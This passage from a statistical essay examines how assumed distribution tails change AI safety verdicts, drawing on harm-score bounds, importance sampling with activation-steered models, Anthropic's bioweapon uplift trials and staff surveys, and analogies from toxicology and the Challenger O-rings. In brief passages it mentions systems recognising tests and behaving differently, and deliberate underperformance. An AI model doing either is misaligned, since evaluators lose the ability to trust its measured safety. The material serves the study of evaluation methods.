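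Their method needs three numbers at the cut-off: the share of observations above it (β), the height of the density there (η), and how steeply the density is falling (ν). A convex curve never drops below its tangent, so the area under it near the cut-off is at least that of a triangle with height η and base η/ν. The rest of the tail could lie anywhere. For a threshold at least η/ν above the cut-off, the worst-case exceedance probability is therefore

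β − η²/(2ν)

With a cut-off of 5, the lognormal gives β = 0.05, η = 0.0211 and ν = 0.0113. Subtracting the triangle's 0.0197 from β leaves a worst case of 3.0%. Taking η and ν from the log-logistic gives 3.4%, so the choice between the two curves makes little difference. But the formula does not contain the threshold, so the lognormal worst case is 3.0% whether the threshold is 20, 100 or a million, and the worst-case mean is infinite.

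Raising the cut-off to 15 lowers the lognormal's worst case to 0.17%, just within the tolerance. But only 0.28% of scores lie above 15, and measuring the height and slope of the density there would take so many responses that the evaluator could probably count the scores above 20 instead. Lam and Mottet acknowledge that their bound can be too pessimistic, and recommend it mainly for small samples. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the tail is convex. A rare kind of query with its own cluster of severe responses would violate that assumption by putting a bump in the tail.

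Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, start from a fitted distribution and allow every distribution within a certain distance of it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood advantage of one distribution over another on data from the first. If the fitted exceedance probability is p, the worst case within a distance δ is the larger value q that satisfies

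q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = δ

For the lognormal at a threshold of 20, p is 0.11%. A distance of 0.01 gives a worst case of 0.85%, and a distance of 0.0003 is enough to reach the 0.2% tolerance. The log-logistic is 0.0145 from the lognormal. A class large enough to include it has a worst case of 1.1%, more than twice the log-logistic's own probability.

Blanchet and Murthy prove that this class always contains extremely heavy tails, however small δ is. If the fitted distribution is a Gumbel, which has a tail index of zero, the worst-case tail has an index of 1 and therefore an infinite mean. They prefer a related family of distances with an adjustable parameter α above 1, for which the worst-case tail index is the fitted index times α/(α − 1). An index of 0.3 becomes 0.375 with α = 5 and 0.6 with α = 2, while an index of zero stays at zero. By choosing α, the analyst decides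 how heavy the worst tail may be, with little guidance from the data.

Robust Bayesian analysis applies the same idea to priors. The analyst specifies a set of priors, updates each with the data, and reports the range of conclusions. Suppose reasonable people give the log-logistic a weight between 10% and 50% and the lognormal the rest, and the data favour neither curve. At a threshold of 20, the averaged verdict reverses when the log-logistic's weight is about 30%, so priors in this set give different verdicts. At a threshold of 100, it reverses at about 4%, so every prior in the set implies the system is over the limit, and the verdict doesn't depend on which one the analyst chooses. But when the data contain little information about the tail, the range of conclusions mostly reflects which priors the analyst included.

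The table compares the methods. Each bound uses the lognormal fit as its starting point, and the last row gives the evaluator's limits.

| Method | Score above 20 | Score above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal fit | 0.11% | 0.00013% |
| Log-logistic fit | 0.41% | 0.022% |
| Markov | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Cantelli | 1.2% | 0.043% |
| Worst convex tail beyond 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Worst case within a distance of 0.01 | 0.85% | 0.16% |
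| Limit | 0.2% | 0.001% |

The system does not pass at either threshold under any of the four bounds, although it passes at both under the lognormal. An evaluator who relied on the bounds would reject a system whether its tail was lognormal or log-logistic.

### Measuring rare outputs directly

Importance sampling makes counting practical for much rarer outputs. The evaluator draws responses from a second model that misbehaves more often, then weights each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimated elicitation probability is the average of

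h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and the unsafe model.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe model does so half the time. A set of 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time, while 500 samples from the unsafe model would contain about 250. If each of those harmful responses had a weight of 1/5,000, the estimate of the original model's rate would be 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

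Angell and colleagues first showed why a single response is a poor guide to whether a request can produce a harmful one. They gave five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

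To build the unsafe model, the researchers compared the original model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added the average difference to its activations as it generated text. This technique, activation steering, needs no further training. Strong steering produces more harmful responses, but the original model may almost never give those responses, in which case a few large weights dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore mixed the two models' predictions or switched back to the original model after the first part of a response. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

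With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and fabricated answers, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

The agreement supports the method only for rates that 10,000 samples can detect. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful response, and even 10,000 samples without a harmful response leave an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the unsafe model can produce every response the original can. But if the unsafe model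 rarely produces some important kind of harmful response, most samples will miss it, and the estimate will usually be too low with no outward sign of a problem.

The method also measures the risk of only one query at a time. A request to Llama-3.1-8B about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about 1 in 8 million, but one of its 25 paraphrases had a probability of 28%. An evaluator with a precise estimate for only the first wording would badly misjudge the system, so a verdict about deployment still depends on which queries the evaluator chose, or on a forecast for untested ones. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The researchers tested it only on single-turn conversations with models that don't reason at length before answering.

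### The assumptions that remain

Benchmark prompts are rarely independent, because their writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce 1,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 290, which raises the clean-run limit from 0.3% to about 1%.

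Sequential tests can relax the independence assumption. *agent-risk* (2026), which certifies changes to AI agents, proves that its limit on false certification holds without independence as long as, given the earlier episodes, each episode's probability of harm is at least the unacceptable rate. It needs independence only to calculate how often an acceptable agent passes. But related prompts can violate even this weaker condition. After several clean results from one template, the probability of harm on the next prompt from that template may be below the unacceptable rate, even though the agent's average over all templates is at or above it.

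A representative sample matters even more. Kaur points out that if harm occurs only on queries that are almost absent from the test but common in deployment, a test that finds no harm puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks might be more similar to real attackers' prompts.

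A system might also recognise the test and behave differently. Thousands of clean responses could then reflect a single decision to behave well, and Kaur argues that together they could provide no more information than that decision does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limitation of evaluations.

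*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the most dangerous capability that a set of tests detects as a lower bound on what the system can do, so a system can cross a threshold without the tests detecting it. The probability of missing the crossing is exp(−R), where R is the integral of the tests' sensitivity, r(u), over danger levels u from the threshold to the system's true level. For example, if the sensitivity is a constant 2 and the system is half a unit past the threshold, R is 1 and the tests miss the crossing 37% of the time. If no test covers that range, R is 0 and the tests always miss it.

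The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accepts the argument that a system is safe because it is unable to cause harm, if its capabilities are low enough. It expects evaluators to show that the system did not deliberately underperform and that they tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. It would have less confidence in the argument as results approach a threshold.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. A calculated probability is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound, and the underlying theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. The overall probability of failure is

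P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an evaluator estimates a system's failure rate at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the evaluation is flawed and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability of failure is then about two in a million. If enough clean trials lowered the evaluator's estimate to one in ten million, the overall probability would still be about 1.1 in a million. The possible flaw contributes one in a million of that, and more trials of the same kind do not reduce its contribution. A second evaluation could reduce it if it used different queries and a different judge of harm, making it unlikely to share the flaw.

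## When the shape changes the verdict: uplift trials and staff surveys

Counting rare failures takes thousands of trials, but uplift studies seldom have more than 200 participants, and some have fewer than 20. Each person contributes one score or one opinion. Evaluators compare a ratio of average scores, or a summary of the opinions, with a threshold.

As with the severity scores, the assumed shape matters most when the threshold is far from the estimate. It also matters when the verdict rests on a mean or a ratio, because a few unusual results can move either a long way. Published uplift studies contain examples of both. (The probabilities calculated from their figures here are illustrative.)

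### A planning trial with 8 to 10 people per group

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

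Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5× or more would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out needing them. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards.

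A rule based only on the estimate would have cleared Opus 4. But the uplift would have been 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and in a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would reduce the average by that much.

How likely the true uplift was to exceed each threshold depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic does not give where it reports the trial. It could be the standard deviation of people's scores, a 95% margin of error for the average, or the standard error of the average. Let T and C be the true averages with and without the model. If C is positive, the uplift T/C exceeds a threshold k exactly when T − kC is above zero. If both estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s, then T − kC has

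mean 63 − 25k and standard deviation s√(1 + k²)

With nine people per group and a standard deviation of 13, s is 13/√9, or 4.3. At k = 2.8, the mean is −7 and the standard deviation is 12.9, so the chance that the uplift exceeds 2.8× is 29%. The table gives the results for all three meanings. The last row excludes negative control averages, which are impossible.

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 above 2.8× | Opus 4 above 5× | Sonnet 4 above 2.8× |
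|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 29% | 0.25% | 1.4% |
| 95% margin of error | 36% | 3.3% | 7% |
| Standard error | 41% | 15% | 21% |

Anthropic's refusal to clear Opus 4 at 2.8× was reasonable under every reading. At 5×, the chance varies by a factor of 60.

The standard-error reading is hard to believe. A standard error of 13 points with nine people implies a standard deviation of 39, and scores between 0% and 100% with an average of 25% can't have a standard deviation much above 43. Nearly everyone in the control group would have had to score close to 0% or 100%, which is unlikely under a rubric that grades many steps. The other two readings are plausible, but their chances of exceeding 5× differ by a factor of 13. The shape of the errors also matters at 5×. If "±" is a standard deviation, replacing the normal distribution with Student's t (16 degrees of freedom) raises the chance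 of exceeding 5× from 0.25% to 0.6%, but leaves the chance of exceeding 2.8× at about 30%.

The decision to clear Sonnet 4 depends more on the missing definition of "±". Someone who would accept a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold would clear it if "±" is a standard deviation, but not if it is a margin of error. Anthropic also had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including tests by biosecurity experts. But the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model, so the score may have been too low.

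Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still includes the 2.53× figure from the Opus 4 trial in its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that had not gone through the trial. The report gives only the 2.8× threshold beside that figure. By then Anthropic was applying the stricter safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, so they no longer depended on a new trial.

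### Ratios with an uncertain denominator

An uplift estimate can have a heavy tail even when both averages have normal errors, because a control average near zero makes the ratio enormous. For a large k, the uplift exceeds k when C lies between zero and T/k. The probability of this is roughly

f(0) × T/k

where f(0) is the probability density of C at zero. Doubling k halves the probability, as in a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which has an infinite mean.

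How much this tail matters depends on how many standard errors separate the control average from zero. If "± 13" is a standard deviation, the control average is 5.8 standard errors from zero, and f(0) is so small that the heavy tail contributes a probability of less than one in a million. Fieller's theorem, the standard method for putting an interval around a ratio of two averages, then gives a 95% interval of 1.8× to 3.9×. If "± 13" is a standard error, the control average is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. The interval then starts at 1.05× and has no upper limit, because the data can't exclude a control average of zero at 95% confidence.

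Even in that extreme case, the shape of the error distribution has little effect at Anthropic's thresholds. Switching to lognormal errors with the same means and standard deviations, which keeps both averages above zero, lowers the chance of exceeding 5× only from 15% to 13%. It lowers the chance of exceeding 20× from 2% to 0.01%.

Ratios of scores also have a ceiling, because nobody can score above 100%. With a control average of 25%, the largest possible uplift is 4×. The true uplift could exceed the upper threshold of 5× only if the control group's true average was below 20%, so crossing that threshold depended partly on how well people did without Claude.

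The design of a study can move this ceiling, as a later trial illustrates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, describes a trial in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above 2× in mean scores would be an important sign of increasing capability, and the result was 1.97×. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which implies a control average of about 0.339. The assisted group would have reached the threshold if its average had been about one percentage point higher.

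These experts had four days, compared with two in the equivalent trial of Opus 4. The control group averaged about 0.34, up from 0.27, which lowered the largest possible uplift from 3.7× to 2.9×. This made a 2× uplift harder to reach in the longer trial.

With the estimate this close to the threshold, no choice of distribution would have settled whether the true uplift exceeded 2×. If each average had a standard error of 4 points, for example, the chance that it did would be about 45%. The result was further from the threshold on a second criterion, based on the number of critical errors in the protocols. The assisted group averaged 5.8 errors, and the threshold was fewer than 4.5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk, but acknowledged that ruling it out was less clear than it would have liked.

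### Medians, means and best scores

In the same system card, one verdict depends on the choice between a median and a mean. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.5 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the benchmark limits below which Anthropic could easily answer "no". On one suite of research tasks it scored 0.604, just above the limit of 0.6. Anthropic therefore gave some weight to a survey of its technical staff.

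The 18 participants came mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work, then estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic would rule out the capability if fewer than half thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median boost was below 3×. Nobody thought it could. The median gain was 100%, or 2×, so the model passed. But the mean gain was 220%, or 3.2×, and a rule that required a mean below 3× would have failed it. (This takes "3×" to mean triple the original productivity. If it meant a gain of 300%, the mean would pass too.)

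The gap between the two figures comes from the upper half of the answers. Nine people reported gains of at least 100%. The other nine contributed less than 900 percentage points to a total of 3,960, so the top nine must have averaged more than 340%, or 4.4×. If the highest answer was above 560%, the mean without that person would have been below 3×.

If we assume a lognormal distribution with this median and mean, the standard error of the mean gain from 18 answers is about 100 percentage points, so a mean of 3.2× is almost no evidence of whether the true mean is above 3×. Under the same assumption, the chance that the true median is above 3× is only about 3%. The median is therefore a much more stable basis for a verdict, but it doesn't reflect the size of the largest gains.

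Those gains could matter. If 17 people double their output and one produces 20 times as much, the median is 2× but the group's total output triples. The mean is the better measure when everyone's work adds up to the total, but a poor one when the fastest person has to wait for the others or when the largest self-reported gains are exaggerated. Judging whether productivity has crossed a threshold therefore requires assumptions about both the distribution of individual gains and how they combine.

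Anthropic repeated the survey with 16 people for Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including a wider range of roles. It reported gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, but no mean. These figures are consistent with a mean gain anywhere from 107% to 358%, or 2.1× to 4.6×, so outsiders can't tell whether the mean was above or below 3×. Anthropic described the estimates as more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users. Since the median was the same as for Opus 4.5, any fall since that survey must have been elsewhere in the distribution.

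The best score and the mean can also lead to different verdicts. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, Opus 4.5 had to build software to improve a weaker model's performance at a text-based task, and the threshold was a score of 0.9. Its best score was 0.975 but its mean was below 0.9, and Anthropic counted the threshold as crossed. Using the best score is cautious when the concern is what a model can ever do, but the verdict then depends partly on how many times the evaluator runs the task.

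### A laboratory trial with 153 people

A written plan is a weak proxy for laboratory work, as Anthropic acknowledged when it reported the planning trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen group also had the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

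The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are so small that the ratio would have been 2.0 if two people in the internet group had succeeded instead of five. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

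Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a "typical" new task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that average effects above 2.6× are excluded, but the Bayesian model still leaves a probability of about 2.5% above that level, and the interval does not show how this probability is distributed.

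Two curves with the same median of 1.39× and the same 95% interval on a logarithmic scale can illustrate the range of possibilities. One is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.323. The other, a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.199, has much heavier tails.

| Uplift above | Normal | Student's t | Ratio of t to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 13% | 8.3% | 0.6 |
| 2.8× | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.3 |
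| 5× | 0.0037% (1 in 27,000) | 0.38% (1 in 260) | 100 |
| 10× | 1 in 2 billion | 0.11% (1 in 920) | 2 million |

The curves cross at 2.62×, the end of the interval. Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8× is just beyond that point, so the curves nearly agree there, with a probability of about 2%. At 5×, they differ by a factor of about a hundred. Someone who tolerates a probability of 1 in 1,000 would rule out a fivefold uplift under the normal curve but not under the t-distribution. A rule based on expected uplift would be even more sensitive, because the t-distribution on this scale implies an infinite mean. (Anthropic's thresholds applied to scores on a written plan, so they serve here only as reference points.)

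Hong and colleagues report an 85.5% probability that the effect on a new task is positive. The normal curve gives 85% and the t-distribution 90%, so the normal fits better in the middle, but this is little evidence about the tail. There is reason to expect a heavier tail, because the trial had only five tasks from which to estimate how much the effect varies between tasks, and predictions for a sixth could be badly wrong. The researchers compared four Bayesian models and found broadly consistent pooled estimates. However, the models differed in how they shared information across tasks and whether they allowed for individual skill, so the comparison did not test different tails.

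The possible effect is also capped here, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. In the internet group, 55% of participants succeeded at growing cells, so help could have raised that rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. A fivefold effect is possible only for tasks at which at most one person in five succeeds unaided. A forecast for a "typical" task combines tasks with very different ceilings.

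The result is also specific to the mid-2025 models that participants used, and participants varied in their skill at getting help from those models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as a worst case for the most capable systems.

### How a doubling affects rare outcomes

An uplift threshold is useful only if it corresponds to some increase in risk. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Any such model needs a distribution of outcomes, and the same uplift can have very different effects under different tails.

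Suppose AI assistance doubles every outcome, such as the damage from each attack. An outcome now exceeds x if it would previously have exceeded x/2, so the exceedance probability grows by a factor of

S(x/2)/S(x)

This factor is 2^a at every threshold under a Pareto distribution with exponent a, but it increases with the threshold under a lognormal. The table compares the lognormal from the earlier severity example with a Pareto whose exponent, 1.83, matches that of the log-logistic's tail.

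| Threshold | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 130 |

At a threshold of 5, a doubling makes exceedances about three and a half times as common under both distributions, but at 1,000 the multipliers under the two distributions differ by a factor of 36.

Doubling every score raises the probability of exceeding a threshold of 100 from 1.3 to 32 in a million under the lognormal, and from 219 to 779 in a million under the log-logistic. The relative increase is larger under the lognormal, which has the lighter tail, but the absolute increase is 18 times as large under the log-logistic. The system would therefore fail a rule against a more than tenfold rise in the probability of a catastrophe under the lognormal and pass it under the log-logistic, even though the log-logistic implies far more additional catastrophes. A limit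 on the absolute increase could give the opposite verdicts.

### A twofold acceleration of AI research

Productivity surveys are now also used as evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low, mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of the company's AI research. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement, for example by asking how much more computing power an earlier model would have needed to match a newer one. It estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been relatively steady for about a year.

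In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of about fourfold among its staff. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and it estimated that reaching this through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40×. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, disputes this reasoning in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* and estimates that about 5× would be enough.

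Part of the disagreement is about what a fourfold uplift means. Redwood considers a strict definition, in which the company would value having its AI systems as much as having employees who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A looser definition asks how much longer people would take to do their current tasks without AI. The looser figure can be much higher, because people use AI for low-value work that they would otherwise skip. Even a true fourfold speed-up may cover only some activities. If it applies to half of someone's working time, their overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6×.

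Redwood's best guess under the strict definition is about 1.55×, which it holds with low confidence. Redwood also says that Anthropic published almost nothing about the survey's questions or how long people spent on them, so readers can't tell which kind of uplift the fourfold figure represents.

The other part of the disagreement is about a response curve, in this case the one linking staff productivity to AI progress. Redwood assumes that the pace of AI research is proportional to

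L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the speed-up in labour and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. It also assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress, and that larger training runs produce the rest. If only labour speeds up, overall progress is therefore

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

times as fast as before. With L = 4, this gives about 1.75, just short of the threshold. To reach 2, L must be about 5.3.

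Redwood is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The results below use the same formula with those values.

| Exponent on labour | Progress with a 4× labour speed-up | Labour speed-up needed for 2× progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

If the fourfold figure were accurate under the strict definition, only the highest of the three exponents would put Anthropic over its threshold. In this formula, Anthropic's figure of about 40× corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, below Redwood's plausible range. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Redwood trusts the formula for speed-ups of less than about 30×. Redwood reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about 8×.

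These estimates all extend a curve well beyond the speed-ups that Redwood believes AI companies have experienced, so we can't tell from existing data which is right. At 1.55×, the three exponents in the table imply accelerations of only 1.1× to 1.2×, which would be hard to distinguish in a record of past progress. The verdict on Mythos Preview depends much less on the exponent if Redwood's low estimate of the uplift is correct than if the fourfold figure is correct.

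Redwood also objects to Anthropic's argument that any recent AI-caused increase in the pace of progress would have come from earlier models, not the one under assessment. Redwood thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more.

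## What other fields found when they fitted several tails to the same data

Researchers in other fields have extended curves beyond their data for decades. In the four cases below, they could use the data to rule out some shapes but not to identify the right tail. In two of the cases the conclusion was still clear, because every plausible curve put the answer on the same side of the threshold.

### Cancer risk at low doses

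Regulators may want to know what dose of a carcinogen causes one extra cancer per million people. Experimenters usually give small groups of animals doses so high that a tenth or a half of them develop tumours. To show directly that a dose causes tumours in fewer than one animal in a million, they would have to give it to about three million animals and find no tumours.

The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation* describes two methods. One applies a safety factor to a dose that had no observed effect in animals. The other extends a fitted curve to doses with no data. According to the UK's Food Standards Agency, researchers proposed using a fitted curve to calculate a "virtually safe dose", at which the risk is an arbitrarily low value such as 1 in 100 million. This can mean extrapolating many orders of magnitude below the data.

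Toxicologists can choose from several curves. The one-hit curve assumes that a single event in a cell can start a cancer, so the risk at dose d is 1 − exp(−qd). The multistage curve assumes several steps and adds terms in d² and higher powers to the exponent. Probit and logit curves assume that each animal has its own tolerance, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution for probit and a logistic distribution for logit. The Weibull curve is the Weibull distribution with dose as the variable.

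Suppose tumours appear in none of 50 untreated animals, 5 of 50 given 25 mg, and 25 of 50 given 100 mg. The one-hit curve has one parameter and predicts 7 and 23 animals with tumours at the two doses, which is close enough that a goodness-of-fit test would not reject it (p = 0.3). The other four curves have two parameters each and fit exactly.

| Curve | Dose for a 10% risk | Dose for a 1% risk | Dose for a risk of 1 in a million |
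|---|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 17 mg | 1.6 mg | 0.00016 mg |
| Multistage | 25 mg | 2.9 mg | 0.00030 mg |
| Weibull | 25 mg | 4.4 mg | 0.0050 mg |
| Logit | 25 mg | 5.5 mg | 0.016 mg |
| Probit | 25 mg | 8.1 mg | 0.58 mg |

The highest and lowest doses differ by a factor of 1.5 for a 10% risk and by a factor of about 3,600 for a risk of one in a million.

Mantel and Bryan (1961) tried to make the probit curve cautious by fixing its slope instead of fitting it to the data. They chose a slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose, which they called arbitrary. With data on one potent carcinogen and an allowance for sampling error, their "safe" dose at a risk of 1 in 100 million was 0.00000009 mg per mouse. In the illustrative experiment, where the fitted slope is 2.1, their slope lowers the one-in-a-million dose from 0.58 mg to about 0.008 mg (without the allowance for sampling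 error). That is still 50 times the one-hit dose, so a curve meant to be cautious can be much less cautious than another curve that also fits the data.

Regulators eventually adopted a straight line as the usual default for carcinogens. The data cannot rule it out, and it overstates the risk if the true curve bends upward from zero. There is also a biological argument for it. A chemical may add to a process that already causes some cancers, so that even an untreated animal has the equivalent of a background dose b. The extra risk from a small dose d is then

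P(b + d) − P(b) ≈ P′(b) × d

When a small dose adds to an existing background, the extra risk is roughly proportional to the dose for any smooth curve. If the probit curve in the example is right but the background is equivalent to 5 mg, about 0.3% of untreated animals would develop tumours, too few to notice in a group of 50. Yet the dose that adds a risk of one in a million would fall from 0.58 mg to 0.0006 mg, close to the doses under the one-hit and multistage curves.

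Crump (1984) proposed using the fitted curve only where the choice of curve makes little difference. His "benchmark dose" is a lower confidence limit on the dose that causes a small increase in harm, but one large enough that the limit does not depend critically on the curve. Regulators can then draw a straight line from this dose down to zero. In the example, lines from the five 10% doses give one-in-a-million doses between 0.00017 and 0.00025 mg. These estimates are close only because they all assume a straight line below the data.

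A "safe" dose calculated in this way depends surprisingly little on the tumour counts. A National Academies analysis compared upper bounds on the low-dose slope with the maximum tolerated dose, the highest that animals can take without other serious harm. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.94 for the multistage model and 0.96 for a model-free method. The dose with an estimated cancer risk of one in a million was roughly a millionth of the maximum tolerated dose, and about 95% of the multistage estimates were within a factor of eight of that value. Later evidence has not shown which curve was right, because nobody can detect one extra cancer per million people against the ordinary cancer rate.

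### The Challenger O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The night before the shuttle's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would make the O-rings more likely to fail. The forecast was 31 °F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53 °F. Those flights, with six joints each, provided 138 observations of whether a joint's primary O-ring had eroded.

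Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later fitted a logistic curve to those observations. Their 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31 °F ran from 50% to 100%. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), Draper reanalysed the data with six response curves, giving each the same prior weight. The table shows his results, with standard deviations calculated from his variances.

| Response curve | Mean probability of erosion at 31 °F | Standard deviation | Weight after the data |
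|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log (an asymmetric S-curve) | 97% | 9% | 28% |
| Logit | 90% | 15% | 29% |
| Probit | 85% | 18% | 30% |
| Logit, with the pressure used in leak tests | 88% | 18% | 6% |
| Logit, with a squared temperature term | 54% | 45% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 88% | 22% | |

The first five curves were almost identical over the temperatures of past flights. The sixth, which some people involved in the launch decision favoured, was the only one that made erosion at 31 °F unlikely, and the only one that clearly did not fit the data.

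Averaging the curves widened the interval to between 33% and 100%. Draper calculated that the result contained about as much information as a single observation at 31 °F, compared with three for the logistic curve alone. This extra uncertainty strengthened the case against launching because, as Donnelly pointed out in the published discussion of the paper, greater uncertainty about the probability of erosion raises the expected probability that a joint will fail, even if the average probability of erosion stays the same.

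NASA launched the shuttle, a joint failed, and seven astronauts died. The disaster was consistent with the high estimates, but no one could tell from it which estimate was best, because erosion probabilities of 85% and 97% per joint both make damage to at least one of six joints almost certain.

The statisticians who discussed Draper's paper disagreed about how to combine the curves. Pratt thought the data showed only that erosion at 31 °F was at least about 10% likely, and even this required assuming that cold never reduces the risk. Lavine warned that more flights above 53 °F would eventually put all the weight on one curve, making the estimate at 31 °F look certain even with no cold launches. Draper accepted that analysts should consider a finer range of curves as they collect more data.

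Tukey objected to averaging the curves at all, because adding nine similar curves with narrow intervals would make the average more precise for no good reason. He preferred the most cautious result among the curves that were reasonable given the data. Draper replied that near-duplicates should share one prior weight, and that a government with a fixed budget can't plan for the worst case of every problem.

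Cox had chaired a 1988 report on the spread of AIDS that showed forecasts from 11 models and discussed their merits in words. He feared that assigning probabilities to the models would give "an air of bogus quantification". Draper answered that without those probabilities, decision-makers would have to rely on intuition and might do worse.

Draper's other example shows a limit of his method. In 1980, ten economic models gave an average forecast of $39 a barrel for oil in 1986, with a 90% range of about $27 to $51. Draper added 11 alternative scenarios and an allowance for prediction error, which produced a wider distribution with a 1st percentile of $14 and a 99th percentile of $187. The actual price was about $13, still below the 1st percentile. Draper considered this price unlikely but possible under the wider distribution, and argued that using that distribution would have led companies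 and governments to hedge more.

For Challenger, better data would have helped more than better averaging across models. Draper noted that there were apparently no adequate engineering studies of how O-rings lose resilience between 53 °F and 31 °F. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA had long favoured engineering judgment over probabilities, so it had not collected the test and flight data needed to calculate risk.

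### Rainfall in Venezuela

Hydrologists often describe rare rainfall by its return period, which is one divided by the probability that a year's heaviest daily rainfall exceeds a given level. To estimate that probability, they can fit a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the annual maxima:

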